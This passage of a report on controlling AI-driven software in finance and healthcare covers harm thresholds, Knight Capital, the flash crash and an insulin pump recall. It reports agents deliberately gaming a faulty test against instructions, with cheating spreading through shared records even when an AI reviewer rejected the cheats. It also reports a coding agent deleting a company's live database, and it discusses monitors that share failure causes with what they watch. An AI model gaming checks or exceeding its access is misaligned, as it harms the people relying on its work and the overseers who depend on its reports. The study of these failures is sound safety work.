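The number has no special scientific standing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed an earlier draft that set the threshold at more than 100 people. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists other changes that narrowed the bill, including an exemption for losses in the value of equity.

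The same event can land in very different places on these scales, if hospitals and brokers borrow the military one:

| Event | MIL-STD-882E | IEC 62304 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dosing model's error kills one patient | Catastrophic | Class C | Not catastrophic |
| The same error kills 60 patients in one incident | Catastrophic | Class C | Doubtful |
| A factory robot costs a worker a hand | Critical | Outside its scope | Not catastrophic |
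| A trading program loses $400 million and ruins its owner | Unclear | Outside its scope | Not catastrophic |

The definitions differ most plainly on a single death, which reaches the top of the military scale but is 50 deaths short of the threshold in California's SB 53. SB 53 still requires a developer to report any death or bodily injury from "loss of control" of a frontier model to the state within 15 days, though it does not define loss of control.

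Sixty deaths would meet the numerical threshold in SB 53, but the model's conduct might not qualify. A doctor whose arithmetic error killed patients would rarely be guilty of murder, so the same error by a model may not count either, unless the model had also escaped someone's control.

The trading loss is forty times the military threshold, but MIL-STD-882E defines monetary loss as the cost of repairs, replacements, clean-up, injuries, environmental liabilities and fines, which doesn't include money lost to other traders. The loss is also well below California's $1 billion threshold.

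The military threshold for harm to people is the better one for deciding what to control, since no hospital would design its safeguards to tolerate fifty deaths. A fixed sum works badly as a threshold for financial loss, because losing ten million dollars would close a small broker but hardly affect a large bank. A more useful threshold is a loss that whoever bears it cannot recover from. Misbehaviour is then catastrophic if it can cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage or financial ruin. The loss of a hand falls just below this threshold, but a robot that could cause it still needs safeguards.

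### Routes to harm

Some software pursues the wrong objective. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends spam because its goal is to maximise email responses. A factory could make the same mistake by rewarding an inspection model for a low rejection rate. Ordinary monitoring may miss the problem because the score that managers watch looks good.

A model with a sensible objective can still fail on unfamiliar inputs. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, discusses software from the health records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in Epic's own checks but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

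Excess authority makes a small mistake more harmful. Syed and colleagues mention a loop that makes 10,000 unintended calls to an outside service. The owner gets a bill if each call fetches a weather report, but may go bankrupt if each call places an order. The coding agent that deleted the live database of the software company PocketOS had far more access than its task required.

Harm can also come from an interaction between parts that each work correctly. Suppose a warehouse runs one program that saves energy by slowing the ventilation when the building is empty, and another that charges the forklifts at night, when nobody needs them. The forklifts' lead-acid batteries give off hydrogen as they charge, so together the programs fill a closed room with explosive gas, even though each meets its specification and passes its tests.

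The last route defeats the safeguards themselves. A common-cause failure is the failure of several components or safeguards at once for one shared reason, such as a power cut, a wrong clock or a faulty data feed. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in a thousand demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each one's failures come from a shared cause that disables both. The chance of losing both is then about

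0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

or one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse. Adding a third safeguard with the same shared cause would hardly help. This is why it matters whether an AI monitor runs on the same model, or reads the same data, as the software it monitors.

### Cheating that spread between agents

Many copies of one model working together can fail through their interactions and a shared weakness at the same time. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on whether cheating spreads from one agent to another. The experiments involved fewer separate agents than the total of 20,111, which counts some agents once for each round they played.

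Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent was cheating if it deliberately wrote code that produced the wrong answer, and honest if it failed the faulty test or reported it.

Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat in a shared record, automatically labelled as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The team instructions partly caused this. One sentence, which said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat without an example to copy.

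In one experiment, catching cheats did not prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but they stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Even the rejected cheats showed other agents how to pass. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents, but this did not stop it from catching the cheats.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the 64 honest agents stayed silent, but their warnings held it to 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

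That last comparison may overstate how much cheating spreads between agents, because an agent and its neighbours would all be more likely to cheat on a problem that makes cheating easy. The experiments that changed only what an agent saw are stronger evidence, though Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, every task was a programming problem, and the networks used a single model. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

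Cheating on a programming test is not a catastrophe, but the result matters because testing the model alone would have shown a 7% cheating rate, when it cheated almost every time alongside certain other agents. Factory inspection agents that share a log of accepted parts would be set up similarly, though nobody has shown that they would behave the same way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes real incidents in which unwanted behaviour seems to have spread between agents, but how strongly it spread is unclear.

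### Whether the risk is new

People who want special controls for AI-driven software often argue that it creates a new catastrophic risk. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The software acts at a speed and scale that people cannot match.
2. Nobody can fully check its behaviour beforehand.
3. Some of the harm it can do is beyond recovery.
4. Existing safeguards suit older software.

The two serious objections are that ordinary software has already caused the same disasters and that institutions slow and filter what reaches the public. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative, but only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years.

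The speed of a failure is poor evidence that it is new to AI agents. Knight Capital's conventional trading software lost the firm more than $400 million in under an hour in 2012. Chin and colleagues accept that loss of control, as they define it, has long been possible. Syed and colleagues list five features that set agents apart from earlier machine learning: they act over many steps, use outside systems, run for long stretches between human checks, interact with each other and meet situations their designers did not foresee. An ordinary trading program already has the first four, at least in part, and agents go far beyond it only in the fifth.

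The institutional objection should apply to scale, but it is stronger in some sectors than in others. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the use of AI in safety-critical areas lags decades behind its invention, largely for safety reasons. That fits hospitals and factories better than retail finance, where a new agent can reach customers' accounts without a multi-year trial, as Robinhood's trading agents show.

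The difficulty of checking is a stronger ground. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to test one by one, and the maker of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, missed its faults. But investigators could find those faults in the code, and a programmer can sometimes prove from the code that a certain error is impossible. An agent that chooses among 10 tools for 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences. Testing a million a second would take about three million years, and there is no readable rule for predicting the untested sequences. Vaid also found that the other agents around it can change an agent's behaviour while its parameters stay fixed.

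Institutions do some of this checking, but not always in time. Hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis software when its weakness was discovered. This probably fits the view of Kapoor and colleagues, who say that institutions need serious reform and treat finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis.

Some harm cannot be reversed, but that is not evidence that the risk is new. Software faults in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, contributed to patient deaths in the 1980s. Institutions can make some financial losses recoverable through insurance, capital reserves or cancelling plainly mistaken trades, but they have no comparable way to reverse a death.

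Whether existing safeguards still work depends on what they rely on. A light curtain that cuts power to a robot works equally well whether a learned model or a hand-written program moves the arm. Code review is much less useful when the behaviour is learned rather than written in the code. Older standards already account for autonomy. MIL-STD-882E, for example, grades software partly by its degree of autonomy and sets how thoroughly engineers must analyse and verify it, but learned models are hard to analyse in this way. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents a US Army safety office's work on adapting the process, so institutions can adjust, if slowly.

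The military standard also ranks safeguards from most to least effective: removing the hazard, changing the design, adding protective devices, providing warnings, and using signs, procedures and training. Engineers should avoid relying on that last group alone to protect against a catastrophic or critical hazard. A written instruction telling an agent not to exceed a limit resembles a sign, so it belongs in the least effective group.

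The argument therefore supports only the narrow claim that open-ended learned behaviour creates new ways for familiar kinds of catastrophe to happen and weakens the checks that used to catch them. It doesn't establish a new kind of catastrophe. The narrow claim holds only where all four premises are true of the same use. Nolla's acne software, for instance, fails the third. A trading agent confined to a small separate account can lose only what is in the account, which may hurt but need not ruin anyone. A general-purpose agent that could change drug doses across a chain of hospitals, with nobody checking each change, would meet all four.

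## Finance: errors at machine speed and trading systems that react alike

On 1 August 2012, a software error at the US broker Knight Capital lasted about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The software contained no AI, but the case is still relevant to controllability because Knight failed to notice, limit and stop what its software was doing, and a firm that runs an AI agent has to be able to do all three.

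### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, the error went back nine years. Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. The trouble began with Power Peg, an old function of the router:

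1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when it had filled an order. They didn't retest the function, which could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In 2012 Knight wrote code for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on.
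4. From 27 July a technician installed the new code but missed one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check.

The new programme started on 1 August. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

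When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for customers' orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system recorded that these orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 trades per order.

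Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account that held trades the system could not match to an order. Several sources fed that account, so they couldn't quickly tell where the position came from. The technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a reasonable guess, since the newest code is often the cause, but the old Power Peg code on those servers then responded to the flag, and more orders went wrong.

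By the time the router stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in another 74. Its trading also moved prices, so other investors paid or received the wrong price too. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

### A limit that nothing enforced

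Spread over 45 minutes, a loss of $460 million comes to about $10 million a minute. The positions added up to $6.65 billion. If they grew evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second:

$6,650 million ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions were building up. At this rate the positions would have passed it in about 0.8 seconds, but no mechanism checked outgoing orders against the limit. Knight's main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had happened. It raised no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. In heavy trading, its figures were also late and inaccurate.

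Knight lost about 7 cents on each dollar of its final positions. At that rate, stopping the router at $2 million in positions would have limited the loss to about $140,000. That limit might have interrupted normal business, because the account also held positions from other sources. But even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, with a loss of about $14 million. These figures are rough, since the positions probably didn't grow evenly, but no plausible correction would bring them close to the $460 million Knight lost.

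A person could not have read an alert in 0.8 seconds, so only an automatic limit could have met the time condition at that level. People had time to act over 45 minutes, but the SEC found that technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Disconnecting the system did not bring Knight to a safe state, because the firm still held unwanted positions worth billions of dollars.

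Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down when they passed their profit-and-loss limits. The firm also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether others could send wrong orders for a different reason. In its compliance review, Knight listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

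An AI agent's error could be harder to catch than Knight's. Knight's router repeated its error thousands of times, and simply comparing the orders entering and leaving it would have revealed the problem. An agent might instead place one order of normal size for a bad reason, and that order would look like any other trade. The error would probably also be harder to diagnose, since Knight's staff made their fault worse even with code they could read. A limit on total positions works without a diagnosis, but it only caps the loss and doesn't identify the mistaken trades.

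### Limits before the trade

Knight broke an existing regulation, the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also reject orders that exceed set prices or sizes, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

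The broker must keep these financial controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a customer's trading agent cannot loosen them. For the agent, the threshold is a hard limit, a bound on its actions that it cannot change or bypass.

The rule has two weaknesses. It leaves the broker to choose an "appropriate" threshold, and it mainly protects brokers and markets. An agent could lose its customer's whole balance through a series of small, ordinary trades without exceeding a credit threshold.

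A rule also works only if the firm builds the controls. Knight's chief executive had to certify each year that the firm complied. The 2012 certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the failure cost, so fear of such a loss was already a stronger incentive than the penalty, but it had not led Knight to build adequate controls.

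European rules are more specific. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a stop function, or "kill functionality", that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. The full text, which the European Commission (2016) adopted the previous July, adds several controls that act without anyone pressing a button. They would have had very different effects on a failure like Knight's:

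| Control | What it does | Effect on a failure like Knight's |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks orders outside a set price range | Little at first, before prices had moved far |
| Maximum order value or volume | Blocks unusually large orders | Probably none, as the average trade was about 100 shares |
| Message limit | Blocks an excessive number of messages to an exchange | Depends on the router's normal traffic |
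| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions | Stops the router early |
| Real-time alert | Warns staff within five seconds | Arrives when positions have reached about $12 million |
| Kill functionality | Cancels unexecuted orders | Leaves completed trades in place |

The throttle suits this kind of failure best. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so a throttle set at 10,000 trades would have disabled it in about seven seconds, when Knight held positions of about $17 million. Only a designated staff member may then switch the system back on. The alert is much weaker, because positions would have kept growing by about $150 million a minute until someone acted.

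ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, explains that a firm may use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one button wired to every system, as long as a single decision can withdraw all its orders at once. The regulation also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, and to have another way to manage the remaining positions. This comes closer to requiring a safe state than requiring only a kill switch would.

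ESMA (2026) issued a briefing on these controls in February, partly because national regulators have not supervised them consistently. According to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm sets any parameter of an order, even when people intervene. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having an employee approve what an AI agent proposes. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* adds that firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. A firm could describe a language model's inputs and what it is allowed to do, but would struggle to explain why the model chose a particular trade.

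### The flash crash of 2010

All these controls protect a single firm, but sometimes the danger comes from how firms react to each other. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010), from the US futures regulator, the CFTC, lists the findings that its staff and the SEC's staff published that September.

The regulators traced the crash to a large sale. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* describes a program that was trying to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, within 20 minutes and without regard to price or time. The program sold faster when trading volume rose. High volume often means that there are plenty of buyers, but it can also come from fast traders passing the same contracts back and forth. In that case, the program sells faster just as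 real demand is falling. Like the thermostat with its thermometer over a radiator, it responds to a reading that is correct but misleading.

The sale was probably not the only trigger. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader with placing sham sell orders on the day of the sale.

As prices dropped, many firms' trading systems paused automatically. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that brokers who usually filled customers' orders themselves sent most of them to the public market. So few buyers were left that some orders traded against stub quotes, which are placeholder prices at which nobody expects to trade. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for as much as $100,000.

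Each pause made sense for the individual firm, since a trading program should stop when prices look wrong. But suppose ten firms are each ready to buy 1,000 contracts, and each firm's software withdraws if the price falls by 2%. If one firm withdraws because its own data feed is faulty, the others can still buy 9,000 contracts. If the price itself falls by 2%, all ten withdraw together and the next seller finds no buyer, even though every safeguard worked as its owner intended.

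Trading firms still withdraw in a crisis. Global Trading's *S&P500 futures liquidity declined 90% at height of tariff turmoil* reports that the number of orders waiting in the E-mini market fell sharply in April 2025 as the firms that normally supply them pulled back. Waiting orders fell less in the market for US shares.

### How circuit breakers work

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone when prices move too far. The exchange compares the current price with a reference, such as the previous day's close, and stops matching buyers with sellers if the difference passes a threshold. During the halt, firms can check whether news or a malfunction moved the price, and buyers can enter new orders.

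A halt can be very short. On the day of the flash crash, the exchange operator CME paused E-mini trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010) says the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders, and that this led to the rally that restored balance in the share market. CME was praising its own mechanism, and we can't know what would have happened without the pause, but the order of events supports its account. Five seconds was enough because programs could act in that time, while people would have needed longer.

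The US also has longer, market-wide halts, which have used their present thresholds since 2013. If the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, trading in all US shares stops for 15 minutes, and it stops again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts don't apply in the last part of the trading day, but a 20% fall ends trading for the day whenever it happens. A separate mechanism pauses trading in a single share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a moving band for 15 seconds.

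A badly designed circuit breaker can make a market fall worse. In January 2016 China introduced one that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. It closed the market on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it. The two thresholds were so close together that investors had a reason to sell before the next halt stopped them.

Exchanges must also be able to act against a single member. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have arrangements for managing volatility, suspending a member's access and cancelling trades. A venue could use its volatility controls in a market-wide fall, and could suspend a member whose order router is out of control, as Knight's was.

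### When every part passes its own check

A group of AI systems can also produce an unacceptable result even when each one passes its own tests. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) proves this with an example from lending. Two groups of applicants are equally creditworthy, but lenders have less information about one group, so their estimates for it are less certain. Each model subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate and approves any applicant whose result is above a threshold.

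In a hypothetical example, the average applicant in each group deserves a score of 650, and the threshold for a loan is 620. The penalty is 10 points for the well-documented group and 40 for the other, so the average applicant in the first group scores 640 and gets a loan, while the average applicant in the second scores 610 and does not. Each model is tested on whether it treats applicants with equal scores equally. Every model passes this test on every decision, but together the lenders turn away far more applicants from the second group.

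The proof shows only that such a system can exist, not how common it is. It also concerns unfair lending rather than a crash, and even a single model could produce the disparity. But it does establish that a regulator cannot infer from passed tests that the overall result is safe or fair, so someone has to measure that result. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues propose measuring it continuously and reducing the agents' authority when it drifts. They acknowledge that this would help only if the important actions pass through the control system and the monitor is quick enough to prevent harm.

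### What agents do in finance today

Professional trading firms have been cautious with agents. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that they used more autonomous forms of AI mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, not for fully autonomous trading. The difficulties it listed included predicting what AI will do and setting reliable bounds on it when markets change quickly. In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while.

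However, EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes the bank's test as a sign that large institutions are trying AI on investment decisions that call for judgement. A simulation puts no money at risk, but it can't fully reproduce how a real market would respond to the agents' trades.

Agents already do back-office work. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of new customers for a consumer credit product. The work used to take several days, and the agents now resolve about four in five cases on the same day without manual processing. One of the most serious faults came from an outdated policy left in the agents' document store, which made them demand unnecessary checks from customers. An internal audit found the policy, which tests that simulated attacks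 did not reveal. Knight's router had failed for a similar reason, because working software could still reach obsolete material.

Retail investors have gone further than the professionals. Robinhood's customers can build their own agents in its app, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *Agentic Trading* (2026). Chen's *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries* (2026) reports that eligible Interactive Brokers clients can let agents trade shares and options without confirming each order. Since June, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase has let assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments from customers' accounts, within limits the customers set, according to The News International.

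The most autonomous trading agents are therefore used by people who usually have no risk department. Most of these users' accounts are small, which limits how much one agent can lose, but a million agents reacting to the same headline might still disrupt a market.

### Agents that react alike

A small similarity between agents can have a large effect. Suppose a million agents each trade $100 of the same share, and each is equally likely to buy or sell. If they decide independently, most purchases and sales cancel out. The typical gap between them is

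$100 × √1,000,000 = $100,000

Now suppose the decisions of any two agents have a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice by watching a few of them. With N agents and a correlation of r, the typical gap is $100 × √(N + N(N − 1)r), or about $10 million. That is a hundred times the gap for independent agents, although every agent still trades only $100 and stays within its own limits. A gap of $10 million might make the price of a small company's shares jump, though the market for a big company's shares could absorb it easily.

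Agents may trade alike because they share a model. Roberts reports that Robinhood's customers choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so two companies could end up supplying the models for millions of accounts. But customers give their agents different instructions and own different shares, which should make the agents' trades less alike. Nobody has published a measurement of the net effect on a real trading platform.

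Laboratory evidence is mixed. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that, in experimental markets, agents built on language models priced an asset close to its fundamental value and showed only a weak tendency to form bubbles. Their strategies also varied less than those of human traders. This similarity would worry a regulator, but agents that all converge on a sensible price may calm the market. The danger is greatest when they share a mistake, such as believing a false news report. The experiment used models that are now well out of date.

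In June, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify price swings in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones. She argued that regulators now need to consider both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the system as a whole can observe and contain what the models do together.

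Breeden raised two possible remedies. One was to include public policy objectives in agents' goals, so that an agent might, for example, avoid selling into a panic. This would be hard to rely on, because the owner might lose money if the agent held on while others sold, and would then have a reason to switch to an agent that gave those objectives less weight. The restraint would also be a learned tendency rather than a hard limit.

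The other remedy was a guardrail, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* put this idea in its headline, but the speech raised it only as a possibility for research to examine and did not propose a design.

Halting the whole market would work much like existing circuit breakers and wouldn't require identifying the AI. Halting only AI agents would require exchanges to know which orders came from them. EU firms must already be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order, so this may be feasible for professional firms. But halting only the agents could cause the same problem as the pauses of 2010 if the agents had become important buyers. It would also leave some of their owners with half-finished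 trades.

Regulators would first have to detect that trading systems are behaving alike. In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose that regulators run their own monitoring agents to look for destabilising patterns in anonymised data from many firms, since no single firm could see those patterns in its own records. They call for varied and independent monitors, partly because monitors might share weaknesses with the trading agents they watch.

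The Bank of England is also studying the problem through simulation, together with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. The project's poster, BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), describes a simulated market in which some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are agents built on language models. Researchers will compare how the two groups interpret information, divide up their money and respond to constraints. They also plan to test what makes the agents act alike under stress and which interventions help.

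The BIS lists the project as ongoing and has not yet published results. The project studies how agents allocate portfolios, so even good results would not explain how trading systems behave within seconds when they compete to buy and sell in the same market. Flash crashes depend on that behavior.

### The dispute over "wait and see"

British politicians and regulators disagree about whether the authorities are moving quickly enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", Computer Weekly reports. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe that the financial sector was prepared for a major AI incident. The committee wanted AI-specific stress tests and wanted the Treasury to designate the main AI and cloud companies as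 critical third parties by the end of 2026, which would bring their services to financial firms under direct oversight.

The Bank rejected the description. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter of 1 April, Breeden (2026) listed years of work that included model risk principles from 2023, regular surveys of firms and a consortium of outside experts. Breeden argued that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, and that the existing rules applied whatever technology a firm used. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and described work on AI scenarios, but did not promise the separate tests the committee had asked for. No AI or cloud company had yet received the critical designation, though preparations were advancing.

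The Bank has a good case that it was not idle. Detailed rules written in 2023 would have been aimed at chatbots. A rule requiring brokers to cap their positions works whether a person, a program or an agent places the order. Premature rules could also discourage firms from using AI to detect fraud or find software flaws.

But most of the work described in the letter was monitoring, guidance and analysis, which would not stop a runaway agent. The letter also warned that the risks could grow rapidly as more firms adopted advanced AI. Three months later, Breeden conceded much of the committee's concern, though not its accusation. She said that the regulatory frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and that it was unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does.

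The committee's case is strongest on stress tests and critical suppliers, because both take a long time to prepare and neither depends on predicting exactly how agents will trade. If one AI company's model failed or misbehaved, every firm that relied on it could be affected at once, even those with good limits of their own. In July the Bank of England was still stressing the importance of putting the regime for critical suppliers into operation.

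## Healthcare: treatment that cannot simply be switched off

A trading firm can disconnect a faulty order router and deal with the unwanted shares afterwards, but a person with type 1 diabetes who switches off a faulty insulin pump needs another supply of insulin within hours. Their body makes almost none of this hormone, which lets cells take in sugar from the blood.

### How automated insulin delivery works

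Automated insulin delivery is a control loop with three parts. A sensor under the skin estimates the level of glucose, the main sugar in the blood, usually every five minutes. A dosing algorithm uses the recent readings and the insulin already given to forecast the glucose level and calculate a dose. A pump then delivers the dose through a thin tube under the skin, and the next readings reflect both the dose and anything the person has eaten in the meantime. Many dosing algorithms are formulas that engineers wrote by hand, but a learned model doing the same job would need the same protections.

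Too much or too little insulin can be fatal. Too much lowers glucose until the brain runs short of fuel, and the person may become confused, have a seizure or lose consciousness, sometimes within an hour. With too little, glucose rises but the body can't use it. The body burns fat instead, and acids called ketones build up in the blood. This condition, diabetic ketoacidosis, develops over hours.

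An insulin pump can add insulin but cannot remove it. In control theory terms, its input u is never negative. The fast-acting insulin that pumps use keeps working for several hours, so switching the pump off after an overdose only prevents a bigger one. The person still has to eat sugar or take glucagon, a hormone that raises blood glucose. If the pump stays off, the person will eventually have too little insulin.

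Switching off an insulin pump is still safe, but only for a limited time. Pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so they have no insulin left once the last dose wears off. The time condition applies here too, because the user has to notice that the pump is off, start a replacement and wait for it to work before being without the pump becomes dangerous.

Suppose an insulin pump can safely stay off for six hours. A person who is awake might hear an alarm after 10 minutes, inject insulin 20 minutes later and wait an hour for it to work, for a total of an hour and a half. If the pump stops at 11 p.m. and the person sleeps until 7 a.m., it has been off for eight hours, two hours over the limit, before they inject any insulin. Six hours is only an example, and the real limit is shorter for someone who is ill or whose glucose was already high.

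### What the usual protections cover

Pumps usually cap how much insulin they will deliver at once or over a set period. If a fault makes the algorithm request 50 units and the cap is 10, the patient gets 10, though no cap protects against too little insulin. The right cap depends on the person, because 10 units may be an ordinary mealtime dose for one adult and a lethal one for a small child. A cap on single doses also doesn't stop a long series of moderate ones, much as a limit on order size would not have stopped Knight Capital's small trades, so the total over several hours needs a cap too.

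Many systems also suspend insulin delivery when they predict low glucose. Suppose the level is 110 milligrams per decilitre and falling by 2 a minute. A straight-line forecast gives 50 in half an hour, well below the usual alarm level of 70, so the pump stops now. If it waited for the sensor to read 70, it would stop 20 minutes later, with more insulin already in the body. But a sleeper who lies on the sensor may squeeze the tissue around it and produce a false low reading, and the pump then withholds insulin that the person needs. For this reason, some systems limit how long a suspension can last.

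If the glucose sensor's signal is lost, the insulin pump can return to a rate that the patient and their clinician set in advance. This fallback can't respond to a missed meal or a long run, but people managed their diabetes with preset rates for decades before algorithms began adjusting the dose.

The pump sounds an alarm for problems it can't fix itself, such as an empty insulin cartridge or a blocked tube. The alarm helps only if the person wakes up and has supplies within reach. A blockage alarm can also come hours late, because at a low delivery rate the pressure behind the blockage builds too slowly for the pump to detect it sooner. Those hours use up part of the time the person can safely go without insulin.

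All four protections run on the pump, and so they all depend on its battery.

### The app that emptied the battery

In early 2024 a phone app stopped some people's insulin without touching the dosing algorithm. The pump was the t:slim X2 from the US company Tandem, which can work with dosing software called Control-IQ. The app displayed information from the pump and gave users limited control over it. According to the FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*, a notice from the US Food and Drug Administration, the failure ran as follows:

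1. Version 2.7 of the app, released on 12 February, could crash.
2. The iPhone's operating system restarted it automatically, and it could crash again.
3. The repeated restarts caused excessive Bluetooth communication with the pump, which drained the pump's battery.
4. The pump could shut down sooner than its user expected, and insulin delivery stopped.

The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States. By 15 April the FDA had received 224 reports of injuries, about one for every 380 devices, and none of deaths. It put the recall in Class I, its most serious category. In August Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) reported 107 confirmed adverse events, with two hospitalisations. The company counted only confirmed high blood sugar and events that needed medical intervention, which probably explains much of the difference.

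Tandem told customers in March to install version 2.7.1 to fix the problem, but some pumps still ran down early, and version 2.8.2 followed on 20 August. In October, almost eight months after the faulty release, the company asked customers to delete version 2.8.2 and install it again, according to an FDA record that lists the cause as a "software design change".

Tests of the dosing algorithm would not have caught this, because the algorithm was working. The app's designers had given it a small role, but it could drain the pump battery that the whole treatment depended on. An engineer who listed only the app's commands, such as requesting or cancelling a dose, would have missed this. One possible remedy is a hard limit in the pump that refuses excessive Bluetooth traffic or reserves the last part of the battery for delivering insulin.

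The preset fallback rate did not help either, because a flat battery stops it along with the algorithm, a common-cause failure. The remaining protections were the low-battery alert, which sounds while there is still power, and any supplies the user had at hand. The FDA's notice therefore told people to charge the pump before going to sleep and always to carry a backup supply of insulin.

It also told them to keep using the pump. The recall was a correction rather than a removal, which makes sense because taking the device away would cause the harm that prompted the recall. A regulator can't withdraw the pump the way it grounds a faulty aircraft, whose passengers are safe at the airport, because tens of thousands of people need insulin that night.

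### Therac-25: an interlock replaced by software

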